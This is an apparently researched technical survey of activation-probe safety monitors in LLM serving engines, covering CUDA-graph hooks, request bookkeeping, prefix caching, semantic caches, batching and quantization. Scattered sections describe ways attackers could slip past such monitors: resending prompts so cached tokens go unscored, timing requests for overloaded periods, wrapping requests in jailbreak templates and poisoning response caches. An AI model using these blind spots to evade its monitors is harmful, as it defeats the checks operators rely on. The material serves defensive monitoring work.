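Adding isn't right for every model. In vLLM, GPT-2 returns a single table that already holds the residual stream, and Undercurrent passes this table through unchanged. Undercurrent stops with an error if a layer returns anything it doesn't recognise. An operator who moves a probe to a new model or engine version should repeat the comparison with research code.

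### Hooks and CUDA graphs

Normally the CPU launches each GPU kernel separately. Each decode step runs many small kernels, which can take longer to launch than to run. A CUDA graph removes most of this delay by letting the CPU launch a whole recorded sequence of kernels at once. According to *DeltaServe* (2026), vLLM and SGLang can often record a complete decode step because its shape hardly changes. Prompt lengths vary more, so in prefill the engines record the parts with a stable shape and launch the attention kernels separately.

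Python hooks don't run during a replay, and the engine reports no error. Tools that depend on hooks therefore turn the graphs off for the whole engine. One such tool is vLLM-Lens, a research plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute.

*ProbeX*, a GitHub project that runs a linear safety probe on live servers and also examines caching and quantization, measured the slowdown from turning the graphs off. With one request at a time, the time per output token rose by 194% on vLLM, nearly tripling, and by 76% on SGLang.

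The alternative is to make the copying part of the recording. ProbeX does this with what it calls a tap:

1. Before the engine records its graphs, the operator inserts a small GPU operation into the chosen layer. It copies the residual stream to a fixed address in GPU memory.
2. The engine records this operation along with the rest of the model.
3. Each replay repeats the copy, and the probe reads the vectors from the fixed address.

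On both engines, the time per token was about the same with the tap as without any monitoring. The captured vectors matched those from Hugging Face with a cosine similarity of 0.9999.

Two academic groups found similar results. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents LMSM, a system from the National University of Singapore and the University of Science and Technology of China that also copies activations inside the graph. On Qwen3-4B, LMSM kept at least 96.4% of vLLM's normal throughput, while the same probe attached through a Python hook kept 35% to 49%. Running at 35% of normal speed takes about 2.9 times as long, which agrees well with ProbeX. On models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, LMSM kept 98.6% to 99.4% of normal throughput. The relative slowdown was smaller because the probe's work stays about the same while the model's grows.

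Blum and colleagues compared OrigaMI with two research libraries for editing one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. NNsight increased the time between tokens by 154%, TransformerLens by 443%, and OrigaMI by 1.2%. All three groups were comparing a fast method of their own with a slower one, so their results may overstate the difference. But they wrote their code separately, and hooks cut speed by more than half while in-graph copying cut it by a few percent. That gap is too large for the choice of benchmark to explain.

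In-graph copying can also fail silently, for example if the engine reuses a graph that it compiled without the copy. The probe would then keep reading old vectors from the fixed address. LMSM guards against this by writing the current step number next to the activations. If the number is out of date, the user gets a standard refusal instead of the model's reply. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues tested the safeguard by removing the copy from a running server, and all 384 affected requests were refused.

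### Tracing rows to requests

A probe also needs to know whose text it is scoring, and the engine rearranges the rows of its shared table at every step. For every request, Undercurrent looks up three numbers in the scheduler's records: the length of the prompt, the number of tokens that the engine has already processed, and the number that it will process in this step. Suppose a step has six rows from three requests, with rows and positions counted from zero:

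| Request | Prompt length | Already processed | In this step | Rows | Positions in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,005 | 1 | 0 | 1,005 (reply) |
| B | 600 | 512 | 4 | 1 to 4 | 512 to 515 (prompt) |
| C | 40 | 40 | 1 | 5 | 40 (first token of the reply) |

Undercurrent assigns rows to requests in order, giving each request one row for every token it has in the step. A row's position is the number of tokens already processed for its request plus the row's place within that request. If the position equals or exceeds the prompt length, the row belongs to the reply. A probe that reads every reply token would take rows 0 and 5 from this step, and a probe that reads only the last token of each prompt would take none. The first hook in a step computes the mapping, and later layers reuse it.

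Zhang, Ruan and colleagues measured what happens when this bookkeeping goes wrong. They used a probe that updates a running score after every token and refuses when the score crosses a threshold. In the faulty version, they stored the score by row instead of by request, and they didn't clear it when a new request took over a row. With the same probe and thresholds, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed, and the service released replies to 878 harmful requests that the correct version had refused. Ordinary traffic caused these errors without any attacker. With the correct bookkeeping, they found no mix-ups in 37,488 requests.

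A second version of the probe scores each reply once, after 64 tokens, and also checks that it has received every vector it expects. Under the same fault, it refused the affected requests. Refusing them is bad for users but much better than releasing the replies, which suggests that a monitor should treat a missing observation as an alarm.

The current tools don't cover every way of running a server. LMSM will not start if speculative decoding is on, and it doesn't support models split across several GPUs. Khatri has validated Undercurrent on vLLM only with a single GPU worker. The single-GPU limits are serious because most of the largest models need several GPUs. OrigaMI does run on split models, and its tests include a 123-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs.

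### Where the probe does its work

Processing an activation can take longer than reading it. Undercurrent copies vectors to the CPU and runs its probes there. Khatri tested it with GPT-2 on a laptop, where eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. Yu and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and the same 1.28 milliseconds would be 18% of that. Khatri makes no claim about overhead on GPUs, where the copying adds further time.

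An operator can run the probe in the background, but the model may then produce activation vectors faster than the probe can process them. Khatri simulated a probe that needs 100 milliseconds per vector, about twice as long as the model needed per token. When the queue discarded vectors once it was full, the model kept its speed but the probe missed about half the vectors. When the model had to wait instead, the probe missed none, but throughput fell by 53%.

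LMSM avoids both problems by running the probe on the GPU. It was also tested with more elaborate detectors built on sparse autoencoders and transcoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many thousands of features, some of which correspond to a recognisable concept. When the CPU evaluated the features, throughput dropped to 22% of normal for one detector and 17% for another, mainly because the GPU had to wait for each result. When the GPU evaluated them, throughput stayed above 96% for both, because LMSM computed only the 15 features each detector used, out of 163,840 in one case and 262,144 in the other.

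Blum and colleagues found that running a complete sparse autoencoder on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and doing so on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, five autoencoders took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU. That memory would otherwise hold the KV cache, so the server could handle about 35 requests at once instead of 50. OrigaMI lets the operator switch such detectors on and off while the server runs, and returns their memory to the cache while they are off.

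These throughput figures don't include the delay a user notices. When a probe in Undercurrent raises an alarm on vLLM, the engine has already scheduled its current step, so at least one more token appears before the reply stops. LMSM shows the user nothing until the whole reply is complete, which makes a clean refusal possible but rules out showing text as the model writes it. Its developers describe a version, not yet built, that would hold back each token only until the probe has scored it.

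### The link between the GPU and the CPU

Some users want the activations themselves and not just a score, for example to train new probes or to investigate an incident later. The activations then have to cross the link from the GPU to the CPU's memory. How much data this involves is easy to work out. A model with 8 billion parameters, such as Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number:

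- one token in one layer takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KiB;
- at 10,000 tokens a second, one layer produces about 82 megabytes a second;
- all 32 layers produce about 2.6 gigabytes a second.

The link on a modern server carries tens of gigabytes a second, so a probe that needs one layer uses a tiny part of it, and even the activations from all the layers fit. Attention patterns can take much more bandwidth, and the amount grows with the length of the conversation. A token with 1,000 tokens before it has 1,000 weights in each of the 1,024 heads, or about 2 megabytes. At 10,000 tokens a second, that is 20 gigabytes a second.

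Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland built DMI-Lib to move activations with as little delay as possible. An operation inside the CUDA graph copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a background process transfers it to the CPU while the model keeps running. In offline tests on an H100, with Hugging Face as the engine and seven hooks in every layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time, while ordinary PyTorch hooks at the same points added 34% to 60%. With vLLM serving live requests, DMI-Lib copied every layer's hidden states (the vectors passed from one layer to the next) with an average overhead of about 6%.

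Those results hold while the link can transfer activations as fast as the model produces them. Yu and colleagues then turned on all 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, which also meant giving up fused attention. They processed only prompts, because prefill produces activations fastest. The overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer delayed the slowdown but couldn't prevent it, because data entered the buffer faster than it could leave.

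An operator can instead set DMI-Lib to skip observing some requests when the buffer fills up, which reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in the overloaded test. One built-in rule drops observations from the newest requests first, so that the traces of older requests stay complete. This is sensible for research, but a safety monitor that worked this way would leave some conversations unchecked when the server is busiest, and an attacker could wait for those times. DMI-Lib does let the operator give chosen requests priority, but a monitor that computes its score on the GPU doesn't have to skip any, since it sends only a few bytes per request across the link.

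### Hooks that change what the model writes

Copying a value can change the computation around it. In Yu and colleagues' test of Qwen3-0.6B, described earlier, hooks on the queries and keys slightly changed the output. The hooks broke up a fused operation and caused a 32-bit value to be rounded to 16 bits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, 3.14159 becomes 3.140625.

The change is no larger than the rounding differences that batching causes and is no reason to avoid monitoring, but it matters for testing. If an operator evaluates a model's refusals with such a hook in place and later removes it, or evaluates them without the hook and later adds it, the deployed system isn't numerically the same as the tested one. Whether this happens depends on the hook's position. Blum and colleagues found that OrigaMI's output matched plain vLLM's token for token when no program was editing activations.

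Breaking up a fused kernel also slows inference somewhat. In OrigaMI, this slowdown remains even when the operator switches the monitor off, because the system doesn't restore the fused kernel.

### Rival benchmarks

The developers of these tools have mostly measured their own work, and the comparisons between tools need care.

| Tool | Developer | Engine | Overhead that the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
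| Undercurrent | Wrynx | Hugging Face, vLLM | No GPU measurement |
| ProbeX | GitHub project | vLLM, SGLang | About 0% per token |
| DMI-Lib | University of Maryland | Hugging Face, vLLM | 0.4–6.8% offline, about 6% online |
| OrigaMI | Technion | vLLM | 1.84% on average for nine methods |
| LMSM | National University of Singapore and University of Science and Technology of China | Hugging Face, vLLM | At most 3.6% of throughput |
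| vLLM-Hook, version 1 | IBM | vLLM | "Small", without a figure |

vLLM-Hook has the most contradictory record. Yu and colleagues called it unusable even at minimal load. At one request a second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds on plain vLLM, and each later token took five to eight times as long. The reasons they give are that every hook made the GPU wait for a copy to the CPU and that the tool prevented CUDA graph replay.

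IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that its tool is clearly faster than vLLM's own extraction feature when the user needs only the last token's vector, and that the delay doesn't grow with prompt length. When the tool reads all tokens, it returns numerically equivalent values and uses less GPU memory.

Both accounts can be true. Yu and colleagues had the tool copy the hidden states of every layer and compared it with a server that extracts nothing. IBM compared it with another extraction method, in a case that needs only one vector per request. A linear probe on the last prompt token is closer to IBM's case. Yu and colleagues' criticism also concerns version 0. In version 1, from November 2026, Ko and colleagues moved the copying into the CUDA graphs by default, as DMI-Lib does. This removes one of the two causes that Yu and colleagues identified. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the new version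 with the other tools.

DMI-Lib's developers also compared it with vLLM's own feature for capturing hidden states. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports how much each tool slowed prompt processing for Qwen3-4B on an A100. DMI-Lib reduced throughput by 14% with one request at a time and 2.7% with 32, while vLLM's feature reduced it by 20% and 42%. DMI-Lib also captured about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's feature.

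These numbers look too high for all the data to have reached the CPU. Qwen3-4B has vectors of 2,560 numbers, and vLLM's feature captured 37 of them per token, or about 190 kilobytes. Thirteen times that amount per token, at the reported 24,000 tokens a second, is roughly 59 gigabytes a second, nearly twice what the A100's link to the CPU can carry. Much of the data presumably stayed on the GPU or was lost. The benchmark is good evidence that copying within the GPU adds little overhead, but weaker evidence about exporting everything.

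### Access through speculative decoding

vLLM acquired its own extraction feature because of speculative decoding. To train an EAGLE-3 draft model, which reads activations from several layers of the target, a developer needs those activations for a large body of text. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes the two earlier options. Developers could run the target in Hugging Face, which is slow and may give slightly different values, or they could patch vLLM's internals and repair the patch whenever vLLM changed.

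Version 0.18 of vLLM offers a third way that reuses existing parts of the engine:

1. The operator configures a fake draft model. vLLM passes it the target's activations from the chosen layers, as it would for a real EAGLE-3 draft.
2. The fake model proposes nothing useful. It stores the activations in a KV cache of its own, which vLLM manages like any other.
3. A connector, which vLLM normally uses to move KV caches between machines, writes the stored activations to disk.

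The trick works because activations, like cached keys, have one entry per token and layer, and each entry is valid only after the same preceding text. Schmitt-Ulms reports that the activations for a typical request take up 268 megabytes, for about 8,000 tokens and four layers of Qwen3-8B. This matches the calculation above, at 8 KiB per token and layer.

At first the feature saved activations for the prompt only, and the engine had to wait for the disk. By June 2026, according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, users could also save activations for the reply, and eight background threads wrote them to disk. The operator still had to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts across several steps. The fake draft model also took up the setting where a real one would go, so a server presumably couldn't extract activations this way and use speculative decoding at the same time.

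A safety probe can't use this feature to stop a reply halfway, because the server returns the location of the activations file only with the finished reply. An auditor can still examine the activations afterwards. The feature also provides only hidden states. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* notes that neither this feature nor DMI-Lib can capture attention patterns unless someone changes the attention kernel.

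Most of the tools above don't support SGLang, and Yu and colleagues describe its built-in extraction and plug-in mechanisms, like vLLM's, as limited. The obstacle seems to be a lack of effort rather than the engine's design. SGLang postpones the residual addition in the same way as vLLM, ProbeX's tap works on both engines, and Blum and colleagues expect no fundamental difficulty in porting OrigaMI to SGLang.

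vLLM's documentation recommends its feature for training draft models, for distillation and for offline analysis, and doesn't mention safety monitoring. vLLM has since added the feature to Speculators, its library for training draft models. The people who wanted faster inference needed the model's activations too, and they got a supported way to read them.

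## Measurements of what prefix caching hides from a monitor

Tools such as ProbeX and OrigaMI can copy an activation only if the engine computes it. With prefix caching, the engine often skips most of the prompt. How many activations a monitor misses depends on which tokens it reads and how often the service receives the same text again.

### What a cache hit leaves out

vLLM matches cached text by the hashes of full blocks, so a request may not reuse everything it shares with an earlier one. In an example from vLLM's documentation, each block holds four tokens, and the first ten tokens of a new 14-token request match an earlier request. The engine reuses the first two blocks, or eight tokens, and runs prefill on the other six, because only two of the third block's four tokens match. SGLang uses a tree instead of hashes. According to LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), requests share a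 branch until their texts diverge, and the engine follows the branches to find the longest match.

Even if the cache covers the whole prompt, the engine has to run the last token through the model, since it needs the output at that position to choose the first token of the reply.

For each reused token, the cache holds a key and a value from every layer but not the residual stream. A monitor can't recover the residual stream vector at a layer from that layer's key and value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the key and value have 1,024 numbers each, while the residual stream vector has 4,096, so many different vectors would produce the same key and value.

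vLLM's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O* (2026) is a feature request for vLLM-Omni, an extension of vLLM for models that also handle images and sound. It shows the gap with two similar prompts sent to the model Qwen3 Omni. For the second prompt, which had 57 tokens, the engine returned 57 hidden-state vectors without prefix caching and only 25 with it. The 32 missing vectors make up two blocks of 16.

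### How much of the text a monitor misses

*ProbeX* measured how prefix caching in SGLang affects activation monitors. Caching barely changed the activations of the last prompt token (cosine similarity 0.99997), so a probe on that token was unaffected. Monitors that read tokens before the last were missing activations at 94.4% of their positions on a workload where requests shared a prefix. Forcing the engine to recompute the cached text restored these activations but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

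The 94.4% mostly reflects the choice of workload, because prompts with 944 shared tokens and 56 new ones would give the same figure. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (Liu, Yu and Yang, 2026) analysed records of real traffic, including more than 20 billion tokens from two public inference services. Text that a service has never processed can't come from the cache, so caching can hide at most the share that the service has processed before.

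| Workload | New text | Most that caching could hide |
|---|---|---|
| AgentX (coding agents) | 3.75% | 96.25% |
| FreeInference (mostly agents) | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| Chutes (agents and human conversations) | 23% | 77% |
| Qwen Bailian (very few agents) | 34–54% | 46–66% |

Real caches hide less than this because they run out of space. On one of the Qwen workloads, a 24-gigabyte cache supplied 40% of the blocks.

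Agents are at the top of the range because they resend the whole conversation at every step, with the latest tool result added at the end. vLLM (2026) reports that the median prompt in AgentX has 142,000 tokens. A monitor that reads only freshly computed activations would cover a few thousand of those tokens.

But the engine computed every cached token once, when the text was new, and a monitor could have read it then. On FreeInference, the history of multi-turn sessions accounted for 70% of all block accesses, and system prompts (the standing instructions before a conversation) accounted for another 18%. A monitor running throughout would already have read most of the hidden text, usually earlier in the same conversation.

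If a monitor starts over with each request, an attacker could hide most of a harmful prompt from it by sending the prompt a second time. The monitor scores every token of the first request. On the second, nearly the whole prompt comes from the cache, so the monitor scores only the last few tokens.

### Whether the last token is enough

None of this would matter if a probe on the last prompt token worked as well as one that reads the whole prompt. The last token can draw on everything before it through attention. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested how much of a harmful request can still be detected at that token, using probes trained on plainly harmful and harmless prompts for three models. The test prompts included harmful requests alone, the same requests inside jailbreak templates (such as role play), and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Doda also built a second detector,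 a sequence model that reads all the tokens of the user's message.

| Model | Plain requests caught, last token | Jailbreaks caught, last token | False alarms, last token | Jailbreaks caught, sequence model | False alarms, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

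For some of the missed jailbreaks, Doda found the original request word for word inside the template. In every such case, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request and a low one at the end of the prompt. For Llama, these scores averaged 0.998 and 0.174.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe's highest score on harmless prompts also averaged 0.998 for Llama. A rule that flagged any prompt with a high-scoring token caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless prompt. A probe fitted to last tokens may be unreliable on other tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the highest score over all tokens, with a direction fitted at the last one, reduced AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. It did not test a direction fitted to every token.

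The sequence model is better evidence that earlier tokens contain information the last one lacks. Doda compressed each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. These models describe how a sequence moves between a few unobserved states, and the detector checks which one fits a new prompt better. It caught more jailbreaks than the last-token probe and raised fewer false alarms. However, Doda did not put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates, so the detector may partly be recognising the templates. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished monitor.

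Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the last token gave better results than an average over all tokens on each of three models. On Llama, the F1 score was 86.3 for the last token and 84.1 for the average (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of a jailbreak prompt reduced the last-token score to 81.5. Accidental changes can also matter. David, Fomin and LeVi found in *Latent Undertow* that a typo rotates the direction a probe reads by 43 to 56 degrees at the affected token, though most of the effect fades within about ten tokens.

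*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares probes on replies instead of prompts. On complete replies, a probe that read the last token did nearly as well as one that averaged across tokens (AUROC 0.972 against 0.982). While the reply was still being generated, the last-token probe caught 62% of harmful replies and raised false alarms on 14.5% of safe ones. A probe that averaged over a sliding window caught 91% and raised false alarms on 1.7%. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested three behaviours in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* and conclude that the best way to combine tokens depends on the behaviour and the data.

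A last-token probe takes little compute and is a reasonable check for direct requests, but it is a poor defence on its own because an attacker chooses both how a request is wrapped and what text follows it.

### Recomputing activations or keeping them

The simplest way to recover interior tokens is to process them again, but the overhead can exceed ProbeX's factor of 2.2. If 96% of prompt tokens come from the cache, full recomputation means processing 25 times as many. LMSYS ran long conversations on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with caches of different sizes. The server handled 145,500 input tokens a second when it had enough memory to keep the old turns, but only 9,400 when the cache was limited to GPU memory, which soon filled up. The replies in this test had only 16 tokens, so prefill was an unusually large share of the work.

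An operator could recompute only a random sample of requests. vLLM lets a request include a "cache salt", a value that enters the hash of the first block. Only requests with the same salt share cached text. This protects privacy, because a fast response can otherwise reveal that someone else has sent the same text. Giving each sampled request a fresh random salt would also force a full prefill, so the monitor would receive every token of the prompt.

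The other option is to store hidden states alongside the KV cache. vLLM-Omni needed this for a reason unrelated to safety. In some of its models, one stage needs the previous stage's hidden states for the whole prompt. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* describes a table in CPU memory with one row for every token slot in the KV cache. When the engine reuses a block, it takes the hidden states from the matching rows and joins them to the newly computed ones. According to the document, the result should be identical to that of a run without caching. However, the table holds the last hidden states of each stage, and safety probes usually read an earlier layer.

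LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a similar store that can hold hidden states from any layer. The store drops hidden states when the KV cache drops the matching text. If the store fills up, it also discards hidden states whose keys and values are still in the cache. That protects speed, but a monitor would then have no hidden states for some text that the engine still reuses. A version for safety monitoring should treat missing hidden states as a cache miss and run prefill on that text again.

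According to Schmitt-Ulms, vLLM's extraction feature for training draft models also works with prefix caching.

Some detectors avoid the problem by using the keys and values directly. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) averages them to estimate how difficult a question is, without storing hidden states. *Prefix Probing* (2025) detects harmful content by adding short test phrases to the end of the prompt. The model processes only those phrases and takes everything else from the cache. Neither approach can use an existing residual-stream probe unchanged.

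### Storing each token's score

A monitor that always uses the same probe can reuse saved scores instead of reading the activations again. It can compute each token's score when the model first processes the text and store it under the hash of the token's block.

The score stays valid for the same reason the cached keys and values do. *PrefixChain* (2026) notes that the keys and values depend only on the text up to that token. So does the residual stream at every layer, because no part of the model uses later tokens. The activation and its score would therefore be the same, apart from rounding, whatever a user writes afterwards.

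This applies to the score of a single token. A combined score for the cached text can be wrong for the longer text. Suppose 900 cached tokens have an average score of 0.1, and 100 new tokens average 0.8. The average for the whole conversation is (900 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.8)/1,000 = 0.17, and the monitor can calculate it only if it knows how many tokens went into the stored average. What it has to keep depends on the probe:

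- For the highest score, one number is enough: the maximum so far.
- For a sliding window, it needs the last few individual scores, because some windows include both cached and new tokens.
- For the attention probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which learns how much weight each token deserves, it needs two numbers per token.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini combines the last two methods. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), it takes a weighted average within each window and reports the highest.

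Changing the probe makes the stored scores useless, because the new probe's scores can't be calculated from the old ones. Stored hidden states would still work if the new probe reads the same layer. An operator who stored only scores could clear the cache when switching probes or wait for the old entries to be evicted. Liu and colleagues found that most reused blocks had lifetimes under 30 minutes, although some system prompts stayed in use for days.

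The three options differ greatly in size. The figures below are calculated from the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, not measured on a server. At 16 bits per number, the keys and values take 128 KiB per token (32 layers × 2 × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes).

| What the server stores | Per token | Relative to the KV cache | For 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | 128 KiB | 100% | 13.1 GB |
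| Hidden state of one layer | 8 KiB | 6.25% | 819 MB |
| One probe score at 32 bits | 4 bytes | 0.003% | 400 KB |

For a fixed probe, closing the gap should take almost no memory and no repeated prefill. The main work is making the engine create, share and delete the scores together with the blocks they belong to.

### Caches that skip the model

A response cache, also called a semantic cache, returns an earlier answer without running the model if a new question is similar enough in meaning to an earlier one. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that major platforms now use such caches at scale. When the cache returns an earlier answer, the model computes no activations for the new question, not even at the last token, so recomputing interior tokens or storing their scores doesn't help a monitor.

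The model also can't refuse a request that the cache answers. If an attacker once got a harmful answer with a jailbreak, the cache could return that answer to someone who asks a similar question plainly, even though the model would have refused. A stored safety verdict on the answer would still be valid because the text hasn't changed, but a verdict on the earlier question wouldn't apply to the new one.

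Attackers can also plant answers for other people to receive, by writing a question that the cache will confuse with a common one but that makes the model produce the answer they want. Liang and colleagues' defence uses a small draft model to write the first 20 tokens of a reply to the new question, and returns the cached answer only if it begins similarly to that draft. In their tests, this reduced successful collisions to nearly zero and kept more than 90% of the legitimate cache hits. A probe on the large model still misses any question whose cached answer passes the check, because the large model never processes that question.

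## Experiments on probes under changed precision, batching and quantization

Even with access to every activation, a monitor can receive different values from those its developer used to train the probe. Developers usually fit a probe once, on activations from a fixed set-up, but a busy server changes its batch size at every step and may use a different number format or a quantized copy of the model.

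### Batch size and number format

Changing the batch size or number format leaves the weights nearly the same and mainly changes the rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how this affects probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran the models at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in 32-bit, bfloat16 and fp16 (which has three more significant binary digits than bfloat16 but a smaller range), and saved activations from four layers at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th tokens of the reply.

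The 768 probes ranged from linear ones to networks with three hidden layers. Half classified film-review sentences as positive or negative, and the other half detected spam among text messages. Khatri trained each probe at batch size 4 in one format and then ran it on activations from the other configurations. One combination, Gemma in fp16, failed because the model's activations exceed 65,504, the largest number that format can hold. Most of the saved values were not valid numbers, so Khatri left them out.

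In bfloat16, changing only the batch size shifted the last prompt token's activations by about 1% of their norm in the two larger models. In fp16 the shift was about an eighth as large, as expected from its three extra bits of precision (2³ = 8). The accuracy of probes on the prompt changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons.

Khatri also applied each probe to two runs of the same prompts and counted how often the verdict differed. The middle columns below separate prompts whose two replies matched at the recorded positions from prompts whose replies differed there.

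| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Replies matched | Replies differed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th token of the reply | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, the unrounded figure is 0.076%, or about one verdict in 1,300.

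### From a rounding error to a different verdict

The increase during the reply occurs because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is generated, and from then on the probe reads the activations of a different reply. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first token of 2.1% of replies. By the 20th token, the two runs were producing different tokens in 25% of cases.

About 96% of the changed verdicts in the table's last row came from comparisons where the replies differed. Replies differed in about 20.6% of all comparisons. Verdicts changed in 12.87% of these and 0.15% of the rest, which gives an overall rate of 0.206 × 12.87% + 0.794 × 0.15% = 2.77%. This matches the measured figure apart from rounding. At 32 bits, changing the batch size altered no recorded token and none of 201,960 verdicts.

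The probe's verdicts are much steadier than the model's choice of first token. The same change of batch size in bfloat16 altered 0.14% of verdicts at the prompt and 2.1% of first tokens. The probe chooses between two classes that usually lie far apart, whereas the model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and its top candidates are often nearly tied.

Accuracy doesn't show most of these changes because it measures how many verdicts are right, not which ones. If 16 verdicts in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 28 verdicts have changed. In Khatri's experiments, the changes nearly cancelled out. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts moved towards one class and 6,813 towards the other, and AUROC moved by at most 0.0005. Accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, so Khatri recommends reporting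 how often two runs agree on each example.

How much a changed verdict matters depends on what the probe classifies. Khatri's probes classified the prompt, which was the same in both runs, so whenever a probe's verdict changed, one of the two verdicts was wrong. A monitor that classifies the reply may be right both times, because the replies differ. The change still causes trouble for an investigator who replays a flagged conversation and gets a different reply with a different verdict.

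### What batch-invariant kernels would fix

A batch-invariant kernel splits its sums at the same places every time, so the order of addition doesn't depend on other users' requests. If the engine always picks the most probable token, or uses a fixed random seed, the same prompt gives the same reply and the same probe result at any server load.

The kernels alone don't guarantee this. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that engines also choose kernels according to batch size, and that two kernels can round the same sum differently. With SGLang's standard settings, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

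vLLM and SGLang offer deterministic modes that always use one conservative kernel for each operation. In Xin and colleagues' tests on a 70-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model, these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Detent keeps the faster kernels but fixes in advance the values that decide between them, which brought the factor down to between 1.04 and 1.17. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead and reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%, in tests with batches of four.

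An operator can't easily reserve determinism for a few sensitive requests, because the whole batch shares the same kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed determinism cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. Results that don't depend on the batch can also still depend on how the engine processes each request. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatches in both deterministic modes when the tests varied prefix reuse, the chunking of long prompts, or the split between prefill and decode.

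A simpler option for monitoring, which Khatri also suggests, is to store the reply and run it through the model again in a fixed configuration. The probe then scores the text the user received, and an investigator can repeat the calculation. Probes on the prompt are stable enough to need neither remedy.

Khatri's figures may be too favourable for a safety monitor. Production servers often run batches much larger than 16 and may use other kernels for them. Classifying spam and film reviews is also easier than, say, telling a cyberattack from legitimate security work, and Khatri expects harder tasks to leave more examples close to the threshold. Khatri also didn't test quantized weights, which change the activations more than rounding in the computation does.

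### Frozen probes on quantized models

The simplest way to quantize weights is to round them. A signed 4-bit number can take 16 values, from −8 to 7, so the software divides each row of weights by a scale and rounds the results to the nearest whole number. If the largest weight in a row is 0.7, the scale is 0.1 and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.1. Adding a single weight of 2.1 to that row would raise the scale to 0.3, and the 0.12 would become 0.

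More careful quantization methods limit this damage. AWQ uses the model's activations to find the weights that matter most, and GPTQ estimates how rounding errors affect a layer's output. NF4 is a 4-bit format whose values are spaced to suit the typical distribution of weights.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest test of how probes trained before quantization perform afterward. Duan trained four sets of linear probes on 16-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. Each probe read the last prompt token in one of six layers. Duan then quantized the models and tested the same probes without retraining them. For comparison, Duan also tested the probes on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of trained weights to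 a model.

| Change to the model | Probe tests | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 weights | 480 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ weights | 240 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Weights and activations at 8 bits | 120 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the main weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of an NF4 model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

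Quantization alone did little harm to the probes, but fine-tuning often made the old probes unreliable. Fine-tuning a model already in NF4 did the most damage. Merging the LoRA weights into the model, a common serving shortcut, was no worse for the probes than keeping the weights separate.

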